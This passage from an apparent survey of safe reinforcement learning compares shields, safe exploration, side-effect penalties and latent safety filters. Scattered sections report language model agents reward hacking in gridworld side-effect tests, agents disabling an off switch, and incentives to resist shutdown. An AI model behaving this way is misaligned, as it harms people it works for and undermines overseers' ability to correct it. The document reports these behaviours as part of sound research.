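A newer method does account for errors in the learned dynamics, at least when the states are few enough to list. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to do the task and a backup policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. At each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's action and following the backup policy afterwards. If the estimated risk is below that step's allowance, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The allowances add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer will accept. With ε at 0.05 and 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.0005 per step.

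*RECREG* includes a theorem that the agent's total risk stays within ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. The proof seems to undercount the risk taken while the backup policy is acting. Suppose ε is 5%, with allowances of 3% for the first step and 2% for the second. Every possible first action carries a 4% risk, so the backup policy has to take that step. If the agent survives, the shield can still allow an action with a 1.9% risk, which brings the total to about 5.8%. The total always stays below twice ε, so a looser version of the guarantee still holds.

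The method can use known transition probabilities, estimate them from experience, or learn the risk directly without a model. To estimate the probabilities with a guarantee, the agent must try every action in every state many times. The number of tries needed grows with the number of states and with the square of the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Some of those actions are dangerous, so the agent may have to cause violations before the guarantee applies. The theory also assumes that any excessive risk will show up within a known, finite number of steps.

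On small benchmark tasks, the method met its safety target in almost all cases, and most of the misses were in the larger state spaces. With known probabilities, it earned more reward than ProbShield, another shield that needs them, on all four tasks compared. On one of these tasks, it was safe 95.1% of the time against a target of 96%, a gap about the size of the measurement error.

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli use a world model learned with DreamerV3, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. They tested this version on Seaquest with two sets of rules. It earned more reward than approximate model-based shielding, a Lagrangian method and plain DreamerV3, and had few violations. One set of rules required the submarine to avoid enemies, watch its oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. Following these rules is close to playing well, and plain DreamerV3 also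 rarely broke them, so that test provides little evidence about the shield's effect.

### Learned dynamics, supplied labels

The methods differ in where they get their model and their labels:

| Shield | Model for looking ahead | Labels | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Hand-built abstraction | Computed from the true state | No violations while the abstraction holds |
| Bounded prescience | Emulator | Hand-written rules using lives, score and screen | Follows a safe path of H steps if one exists |
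| Latent | Learned | From the environment in training, then predicted | None for the real environment |
| Approximate model-based | Learned, with a safety critic | Hand-written Atari rules in training, then predicted | Sampling accuracy only, if the model is correct |
| Recovery-based, listable states | Known, estimated or replaced by a learned risk | From the environment | A limit on total risk |
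| Recovery-based, images | Learned | From the environment in training, then predicted | Depends on the model's accuracy |

Later methods learn the dynamics but still get the labels from outside the agent. He and colleagues assume that the environment provides a function that reports each violation. They note that this is a weaker assumption than having an abstraction, and compare the function to a second reward signal. *RECREG* allows for unknown dynamics but assumes that the labelling function and the automaton that defines a violation are given.

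The Atari labels are a partial exception. The formal definition in Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier paper bases the label on the true state, but their experiments use the labels that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote based on lives, score and screen images. The shield therefore comes close to working without privileged state. Someone who understands each game must still decide in advance what counts as harm, and the graphics must be simple enough for a short program to recognise it.

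Dynamics are easier to learn than labels because the agent can check its predictions. If the world model predicts that the submarine will rise, the next image shows whether it did, but not whether rising was harmful. Suppose someone adds blue pits to the grid world after the shield has learned to avoid red squares. The world model might correctly predict that the agent is about to step into a pit, but a better world model would not help, because the labelling network was never trained on an example that marked a pit as unsafe.

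A classical shield is unaffected when the agent acts on a latent state, as long as the shield still receives its labels, as it did in Seaquest. It is undefined if the labels or the abstraction are missing. Bounded prescience shielding needs little privileged information for its labels, but it is undefined without an emulator.

Replacing the simulator's dynamics with a learned world model weakens a shield, because the model's predictions may not match the real environment. Learned shields also need safety labels during training, and without them nothing defines which states the shield should block. If a program fills in missing labels with "safe", the labelling network learns to classify every state as safe, the shield stops intervening, and the violation count stays at zero even if the agent enters unsafe states.

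Once trained, a latent shield no longer needs labels from the environment. It can keep blocking actions that lead to the kinds of harm it has learned, as long as its world model stays accurate.

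## Methods that count states: safe exploration in tables and side-effect penalties

Shields need someone to label the unsafe states. Two other families of methods don't need those labels, but in their original form both need a list of every state. One family explores outwards from a starting point known to be safe. The other lowers the agent's reward when it makes changes it cannot undo.

### Growing a safe set from a known start

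Suppose a rover has to map part of Mars, and nobody knows in advance which slopes would damage it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeMDP for problems like this. It needs four things before the rover moves:

- a finite list of states, and a rule giving the state that each action leads to
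- a sensor for the *safety feature*, a number that has to stay at or above a threshold *h*
- a distance *d* between any two states, and a constant *L* that limits how much the safety feature can change per unit of distance
- a few starting states that somebody knows to be safe

The agent can measure the safety feature only in states it visits, and the readings are noisy. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values at unvisited points along with their uncertainty, turns the readings into a cautious lower bound *l* for every state. The algorithm certifies a new state s if the current safe set contains a state s′ for which

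l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.

If h is 0, L is 2 per metre and the lower bound at s′ is 5, every state within 2.5 metres of s′ passes.

Before entering a state that passes, the agent also checks that it can step there from the safe set and get back through certified states. It then identifies the states where a favorable measurement could enlarge the safe set, takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain one, measures there and repeats the process. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

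Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of Mars covering 120 by 70 metres, divided into 8,400 one-metre squares, each a state. Slopes above 30° could damage the rover, so they set the limit at 25°. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater it could not have left. A version without the check that the rover could return soon got stuck. A version without the slope check went over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. These runs were less cautious than the theorem requires, because they fixed the width of the confidence bounds and certified states without using L.

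The method needed someone to choose slope as the harm, but not to mark the crater as unsafe. It also needed the rover's current square, the square each move would lead to and the distances between squares. Distance in metres is useful here because the height of the ground mostly changes gradually. Distance between latent states may be useless. In the ball maze, moving the block by one cell might barely change the 192 numbers but could still turn a safe push into a collision. No reasonable value of L would then hold, and the safe set could not grow.

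SafeMDP is undefined for an agent that has only camera images. Running it on groups of latent states would weaken its guarantee, which would then depend on the grouping and on how accurately a learned model predicts the agent's route back to safe states.

### A score the agent never receives

SafeMDP protects against a harm that the designer has named, but many side effects are harms the designer didn't think of, which makes them hard to test for. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by giving each of its small grid environments two scores: a reward, which the agent learns from, and a *performance function*, which the agent never receives and which measures what the designers wanted.

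In Leike and colleagues' side-effects level, a box blocks the way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and every step costs 1. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can push it back. The hidden performance function subtracts 10 from the reward if the box is in a corner, or 5 if it is against a continuous wall. The two standard agents they trained learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the performance function, as expected, since neither had any mechanism for avoiding side effects.

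The hidden score is privileged state, because the simulator computes it from the box's exact position using a rule written for that level. Leike and colleagues keep the score out of training so that a method has to avoid side effects in general rather than learn the rule for one box.

Researchers still use these levels. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions to four language models without describing the goal or the dangers. In the box level, the models' hidden scores averaged 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible ones. Çağatan and Zhao do not treat this gap as important, but if they kept the original penalties, the penalty for a misplaced box was at most 10 points. In that case, the model with the smallest gap left the box in an irrecoverable position in at least 64% of episodes, and the model with the largest gap in at least 95%. *Discovering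 Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses the box level with its hidden penalty, and recreates the same kinds of danger in office tasks such as a database migration.

### Relative reachability

A side-effect penalty has to discourage the corner without any rule about boxes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build one from two parts. The *baseline* is a state to compare the present one with, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* d gives the size of the difference. At each step the agent receives

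reward − β × d(present state; baseline state),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Because this is a penalty rather than a ban, an agent with a large reward for making an omelette can still break eggs.

An obvious deviation measure, whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, fails in the box level. Even after the good push to the right, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact original arrangement, so both pushes receive the maximum penalty. For the same reason, breaking a hundred vases receives no larger a penalty than breaking one.

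Relative reachability instead measures how many options the agent has lost. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. In its undiscounted form, this is the probability of ever getting from x to y under the best possible policy. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where s is the present state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. The max means that gains in reachability do not cancel losses.

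For example, a world might have four states, in which the agent is on the left or the right and a vase is intact or broken. The agent starts on the left and can break the vase from either side. If it does nothing, it can still reach all four states. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so it has lost two of four states and the penalty is 0.5. If it steps to the right, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0.

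A discounted version multiplies a state's reachability by a factor for each step needed to reach it, so it also penalizes delays. With a factor of 0.9, the penalty is 0.475 for breaking the vase and 0.0475 for stepping to the right, because that step puts the left-hand states one step further away.

Suppose the agent acts on a latent state, and the encoder encodes an intact vase and a broken one the same way. Only two states remain, agent left and agent right. The agent can reach both whether or not it breaks the vase, so the penalty is 0.

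An encoder that keeps too much detail causes a different problem. If it also records whether the floor has a permanent scuff mark, the world has eight states, and making the mark makes four of them unreachable. The penalty for scuffing the floor is then 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. The same would happen with the simulator's true state, since the formula counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with human feedback, which would again require an outside source of judgement about harm.

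The number of states is a more immediate obstacle. Twenty objects with two possible conditions each give 2²⁰, or about a million, states. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which makes about 1.1 trillion pairs. At one byte per pair, the table would take up more than a terabyte. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds, and propose using a set of representative states. They do not specify how an agent would find a set that includes a state with the broken vase.

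### Why inaction needs a simulator

A side-effect penalty that compares the current state with the starting state needs only a record of the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

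The *inaction baseline* fixes this by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds no penalty. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt. If the agent does nothing, the vase falls and breaks, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. An agent under this penalty may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

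The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes the incentive to offset, because the method penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. To include delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method has to run forward from both the actual state and the baseline state with the agent doing nothing.

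| Baseline | What the agent needs | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A record of the start | Preventing changes that others cause |
| Inaction | A model, or a replay from the start | Undoing its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | A model, or a replay from the previous step | Ignoring harm that inaction would also cause |

If only the agent changes the world, doing nothing leaves the previous state in place, so the agent can remember that state and use it as the stepwise baseline. If other things also change the world, the agent needs to compare what happened when it acted with what would have happened from the same state if it had done nothing. A simulator can produce both outcomes by resetting to that state, but a robot observes only the first and has to predict the second.

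Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect environment model to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent learned each task over 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. With the relative reachability penalty and the stepwise baseline, the agent avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box levels. With the starting-state baseline, it took the sushi. With the ordinary inaction baseline and the discounted version of the penalty, it put the vase back.

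The simulator also provided the score used to choose β. For each penalty in each level, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one with the highest average performance, which is the hidden score that the agent never received. Without a simulator, a designer would have no such score to use for tuning.

Relative reachability is undefined without a list of states. In any world that changes by itself, the two inaction baselines are also undefined without a model or replays. If the method runs on latent states, it measures the wrong thing, namely the loss of whatever distinctions the encoder happens to make.

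### From counting states to pursuing goals

*Attainable utility preservation* removes the count. A designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. With N auxiliary reward functions, the agent trains on

R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking the given action. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, unlike Krakovna and colleagues' standard measure. In one of their tests with the ordinary inaction baseline, agents that paid only for losses disabled an off switch, while agents that paid for any change left it alone.

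In the vase example, the agent could have two auxiliary goals. One gives 1 point for every later step on which the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 point for every later step the agent spends on the left. With γ = 0.9, each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing while on the left. Breaking the vase cuts the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the average change is 5. If both goals had depended only on the agent's position, the penalty would have been 0. The method relies on at least some goals depending on things people care about.

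*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives a reason to expect small penalties for reversible actions. If the agent can travel between two states in at most k steps in either direction, their values for any auxiliary goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the paper's discount of 0.97, a change the agent can undo in one step alters the value by at most 1, while an irreversible change could alter it by up to about 33.

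The method also avoids replays because both Q values start from the present state. A trained network can estimate what doing nothing would lead to, so no one has to simulate it. This learned prediction replaces the simulator's model, but it may be wrong.

### The SafeLife experiment

An earlier paper by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested this penalty only in gridworlds with a few dozen states. To try it in a larger environment, Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley built from Conway's Game of Life and described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). In that game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and whether it survives depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. A SafeLife agent moves around the grid, creating patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Nearby green patterns do not affect its reward, and a careless agent destroys them.

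To score side effects, SafeLife runs a copy of the starting board without an agent for the length of the episode, then samples 1,000 further states from this board and from the agent's board. The score reflects how many green cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one board's average arrangement into the other's. Wainwright and Eckersley reserve this score for testing because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells in particular. SafeLife can also supply an impact signal at every training step, and *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on it. SARL depends on the simulator's cost signal in the same way as constrained learning.

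Turner and colleagues used no such signal. Their training had three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent acted at random. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, learned to summarise each game screen in a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For 1 million steps, a second network learned how much of this auxiliary reward the agent could obtain after each action.
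3. For 3.9 million steps, a new agent trained on the task reward minus the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared it with ordinary PPO on four tasks, usually with four sets of eight random levels for each:

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
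| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Create patterns near random cell spawners | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the static tasks. With this penalty, the agent usually got no reward near the spawners, where cells change regardless of its actions.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, the same settings produced just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%, and Turner and colleagues found that results depended heavily on which levels were randomly generated. In the main comparison, they also tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

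According to an appendix, the autoencoder used for the auxiliary reward learned from shrunken grayscale images of the rendered game screen, while "all other learning used the internal SafeLife state representation". The auxiliary reward therefore needed no labels or coordinates, which made it less dependent on privileged state. But the agent read an exact grid of cell types, so the experiment did not test an agent that acts from images. Turner and colleagues note that the method was still untested in partially observable environments.

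They could not fully explain why one number was enough, or why using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave surprising results. They suspect that destroying patterns reduces the value of a wide range of goals. The game's graphics may also have helped. Living cells make up much of what changes on a SafeLife screen, so an encoder that has to reconstruct the screen can hardly avoid representing them. In a photograph of a kitchen, a vase might be a few dozen pixels, and an encoder limited to one number would probably represent the lighting instead.

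### Objections and replies

Inaction is not always safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that, under the stepwise baseline, an agent driving such a car receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because inaction at any moment would end in a crash and the spill adds nothing to that damage. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to write that default for each task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well an agent performs, so a penalty of zero does not show that the agent behaved well.

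Chaotic environments are also a problem, because almost any action leads to a different future. The agent either stops acting or has a penalty so small that it ignores real damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than single trajectories, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. SafeLife's score makes a similar comparison with its 1,000 samples, but it uses the simulator to produce them.

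Not all impact is bad, either. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose agent receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that distinguish poison from oxygen, but would then be specifying harm by hand, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

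Offsetting is sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door but does not reward it for closing it. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed permitting offsetting but continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task stays completed, so that it has no reason to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that the continuing reward could outweigh later side effects, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that the agent would gain a reason to resist being switched off.

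*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that these methods protect the agent's own options. If a robot locks someone's medicine in a cupboard and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so its penalty is close to zero even though the owner has lost access to the medicine. A perfect simulator would not fix this, because the formula measures the robot's options rather than the owner's.

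λ is also hard to set. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was too high. The usual approach is to start high and lower λ until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts λ in response to observed losses, much as the Lagrangian method does, so something outside the agent still has to report the losses.

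Other recent work changes what is compared. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only decreases in a set of imagined action values, so improvements are not penalised. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for controlling AI agents that call software tools. Instead of computing reachability, its method looks up how reversible each call is in a registry of declarations, which people have to write and review.

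Attainable utility preservation is the only method in this group that an agent could run on a latent state without a list of states, a replay or any labels. It works less well there because its networks estimate the value of each goal from what the encoder has kept. It penalizes the wrong changes if the auxiliary goals depend on lighting or the agent's position rather than on the vase. The SafeLife score could reveal such a failure only because a simulator had replayed the board without the agent and stored which cells were green.

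## Safety filters computed on learned latent states

Like attainable utility preservation, a safety filter can use trained networks to estimate the values it needs. Classical safety filters come from control theory and compute, for every state, whether the agent can still avoid failure. A group centred on Carnegie Mellon University has done this calculation in learned world models, in a series of papers all co-authored by Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy.

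### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 3 metres per second. Each second it can brake, which lowers its speed by 1 metre per second before it moves, so it needs 2 + 1 = 3 metres to stop. If the wall is 2 metres away, the cart hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds all the states like this one. It starts from a failure set and a *margin function* ℓ(s), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the cart, the margin could be the distance to the wall. The method then computes a value V(s), which is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it starts in s and always takes the safest action:

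V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions. With the wall 2 metres away, the cart's margin is 2 now, 0 after one second of braking and −1 after two, so V is −1. With the wall 4 metres away, V is 1 and the cart can stop in time. The states with negative values form the *unsafe set*, which contains the failure set and every state from which failure is inevitable.

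The same calculation gives a backup policy, which always takes the action with the highest value. A safety filter lets the agent's task policy act while the value is positive and switches to the backup policy when it isn't. A classical shield solves a similar problem for a finite set of states.

In the classical version, a person must choose the state variables, write the margin function in terms of them and supply the dynamics, as equations or as a simulator. Exact solutions also require a grid over all the variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, and the six that describe the ball maze need a trillion. Some harms are also hard to describe with coordinates. For example, a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but no simple formula gives the distance to a spill. Equations for the arm, the soft bag and every sweet would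 also be extremely difficult to write.

### The latent version

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the coordinates, the dynamics and the margin function with networks trained on recordings. Their *latent safety filter* takes four steps:

1. Record camera images and actions, including some failures, and train a world model on them.
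2. Label the recorded frames safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that gives a positive number for safe latent states and a negative number for failed ones.
3. Use the world model to imagine what different actions would lead to, and train a network Q(z, a) to estimate the value of taking action a in latent state z. The backup policy learns to choose the action with the highest Q.
4. At run time, predict the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is above a small threshold, let the action go ahead. Otherwise, use the backup policy.

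The third step trains Q to satisfy

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′)},

where z′ is the imagined next latent state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. In practice the equation includes a discount factor just below 1, which makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary vector might not correspond to any real scene. The rollouts are also short (25 steps in the first experiment), so that they don't drift too far from the recordings.

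That first experiment used a simulated car for which the researchers could compute the exact answer on a grid. The car moves at 1 metre per second, can only steer, and must avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so when heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it must start turning about half a metre before the edge. The latent filter received images and the car's heading, while a comparison filter received the true position, dynamics and margin function.

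The two filters were about equally accurate, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.984 for the latent filter and 0.987 for the comparison. The latent filter was slightly more conservative, and the unsafe states it labeled safe made up 0.3% of all states, against 1.1% for the comparison. From 250 starting points where the car could still avoid the obstacle, the latent backup policy kept it safe 240 times and the comparison policy 246 times.

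The test was favourable because 2,000 recordings of random driving covered a small, simple environment well. When the researchers used recordings without right turns, the filter marked a state as unsafe if the car could stay safe only by turning right.

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one example, the filter marked the situation as unsafe when the blocks began to tip at step 14. They did not fall completely until step 28. Across 50 runs, the arm's ordinary policy knocked over a block 36% of the time, and the filter reduced this to 20% without leaving any run unfinished. The experiment also tested a safety critic, which predicts the risk of a violation and was trained on the same world model and labels. Violations fell to 28% with a risk threshold of 0.1 and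 to 22% with a threshold of 0.05, but at the stricter threshold the arm failed to finish 70% of its runs. The latent filter had violations in only one fewer run than the stricter critic, but it interfered far less with the task.

### Skittles and M&Ms

The third experiment used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,000 trajectories of random actions, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. They trained a task policy to make mistakes reliably by using demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs when unfiltered and in 4 with the filter. In 3 of those 4, only one Skittle fell out. The filter did not hinder a second policy, trained on good demonstrations, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

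The filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on a table covered with a black cloth, none of which appeared in the recordings. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the pretrained image encoder encoded the new bags similarly to those in the recordings, but the learned dynamics did not apply to bags that move differently.

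### When a world model imagines an escape

A filter trained on imagined rollouts can learn to exploit the world model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and two danger zones. The recordings never show the car entering the second zone. When an imagined rollout takes the car there, it jumps to a safe place elsewhere on the map. Driving into the zone therefore looks like a way out of danger during training.

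Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains between 5 and 10 extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. All of them learn from the same recordings, but each starts from different random settings, so they tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. The method turns their disagreement into an uncertainty score u, after subtracting the randomness that each network already expects. The new margin is

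min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u is above ε. The score has to depend on the action as well as the state. A check on the predicted state alone could miss the jump, since the car reappears in an ordinary place.

UNISafe sets the threshold ε with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. In the simulated tasks, if a new trajectory comes from the same source as the recordings, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps fall below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not how often the filter misses a danger, because the networks can make the same wrong prediction.

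Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. They used two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation, and repeated the test with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. The table gives the share of runs that ended in failure:

| Task policy | No filter | Original latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
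| Reinforcement learning | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Imitation | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Imitation, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% |

The original filter made the imitation policy less safe in both settings. UNISafe was safer in every case, but it interfered more. With the reinforcement learning policy and standard blocks, UNISafe overrode 38% of actions and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the original filter. With the imitation policy, UNISafe left 28% of runs unfinished.

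On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with the original filter but in 8% with UNISafe. The block layout stayed nearly the same throughout, and they say the model cannot reliably filter actions on a tower with an entirely different layout. For such cases they added a rule that stops the robot if even the backup action has an uncertain outcome.

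### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches between two policies can keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If the task policy repeatedly outputs actions that would lift a bag by the wrong end, the filter overrides them each time and the bag stays on the table. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the smallest correction that would make each action safe.

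A *control barrier function* limits how quickly the safety value can fall. Out of the actions that keep the next value above a fraction α of the best value currently available, the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's proposal. If the best value is 0.5 and α is 0.9, for example, the chosen action must have a value of at least 0.45. The filter can therefore make small corrections well before the robot reaches the edge of the unsafe set. (The full rule also includes a small allowance for learning errors.)

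The original Q works poorly for this purpose. Its classifier learns only whether a frame shows a failure, so its output jumps at the boundary and is almost flat elsewhere. Many actions therefore have nearly the same value until failure is close. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty on steep changes in the margin ℓ(z), which reduced its largest single-step jump in a simulated car task from 1.2 to 0.17 without any new labels. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the steepness of the value V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of ℓ. This does not show that V can be smooth only if ℓ is, and they acknowledge that the conditions may not hold in a latent state. The evidence for the penalty is therefore mainly experimental.

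The researchers also changed the training data. Q had learned mostly from the backup policy's cautious actions, but the new filter has to evaluate actions close to those of the task policy, so they took half of the imagined trajectories from the task policy. Without this change, the real robot spilled Skittles in 20% of trials in one test. But the designer now needs the task policy before training the filter, whereas the original filter could be added to any policy afterwards.

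In the car task, the smooth filter's corrections averaged 1.1. This was 45% smaller than the 2.0 average for a switching filter that used the same values, and about 27% smaller than the 1.5 average for a switching filter built on the original classifier. The two filters with the smoothed margin avoided collisions in all 100 trajectories, while those without it avoided them in 97.

The difference was larger on the real robot, which made 20 attempts to lift the Skittles bag from each of three starting positions:

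| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, no smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, with smoothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter turned every spill into a stall, whereas the smooth filter turned most spills into successful lifts by steering the arm towards a safe grasp that the task policy had also learned. So the smooth filter might help less with a policy that had learned only unsafe grasps. Its remaining stalls all came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

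### Choosing the constraint at run time

All of these filters have a fixed failure set, so a new rule requires training a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the failure set with an image. For example, if a robot is sweeping chocolates across a table, the user can show it an image of chocolates in a place where they should not go.

AnySafe replaces the classifier with a measure of how similar the current scene is to the user's image. Similarity between raw latent states was a poor guide, so the researchers trained a small network, called a projector, to extract the features that matter. They then trained Q on many possible constraints by picking random frames from the recordings and treating each as the outcome to avoid. A scene counts as a failure if its similarity to the user's image exceeds a threshold, again set by conformal prediction.

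In the simulated car task, the researchers tested AnySafe with 50 different constraint images. It had an F1 score of 0.971 and kept the car safe from 92.4% of safe starting points. A filter that received the true positions of the car and the constraint had an F1 score of 0.982 and kept the car safe from 98.8% of them. AnySafe classified 8% of the unsafe states as safe with the projector and 48% without it.

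The threshold changed the size of the failure set roughly as intended. With limits of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. Although each average was above its limit, the car still entered the failure set in 8% to 12% of runs.

On the real robot, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden region. AnySafe kept the objects outside the failure set more than 98% of the time. They also compared it with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. When the user's image showed a place between two of these regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did.

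The user can choose where the forbidden region is, but the projector's training determines what kind of similarity counts. The labels in the sweeping task compared only object positions, so if a user supplied a picture of a melted chocolate, the filter would probably keep other chocolates away from that spot but not prevent melting. AnySafe also works only with constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

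### The labels that remain

All of these filters still depend on labels:

| Filter | Labels | Source | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original latent filter | Safe or failed, for each frame | The simulator, or a person for the real robot | Before the filter's training |
| UNISafe | Safe or failed, for each frame | The simulator, or an annotator for the real robot | Before the filter's training |
| Latent control barrier function | Safe or failed, for each frame | The simulator, or a person for the real robot | Before the filter's training |
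| AnySafe, similarity | A score for each pair of images | True positions in simulation, objects' pixel positions on the real robot | Before the filter's training |
| AnySafe, threshold | Similar or not, for each pair of images | Positions, as above | Before use |
| AnySafe, constraint | One image of the unwanted outcome | The user | At run time |

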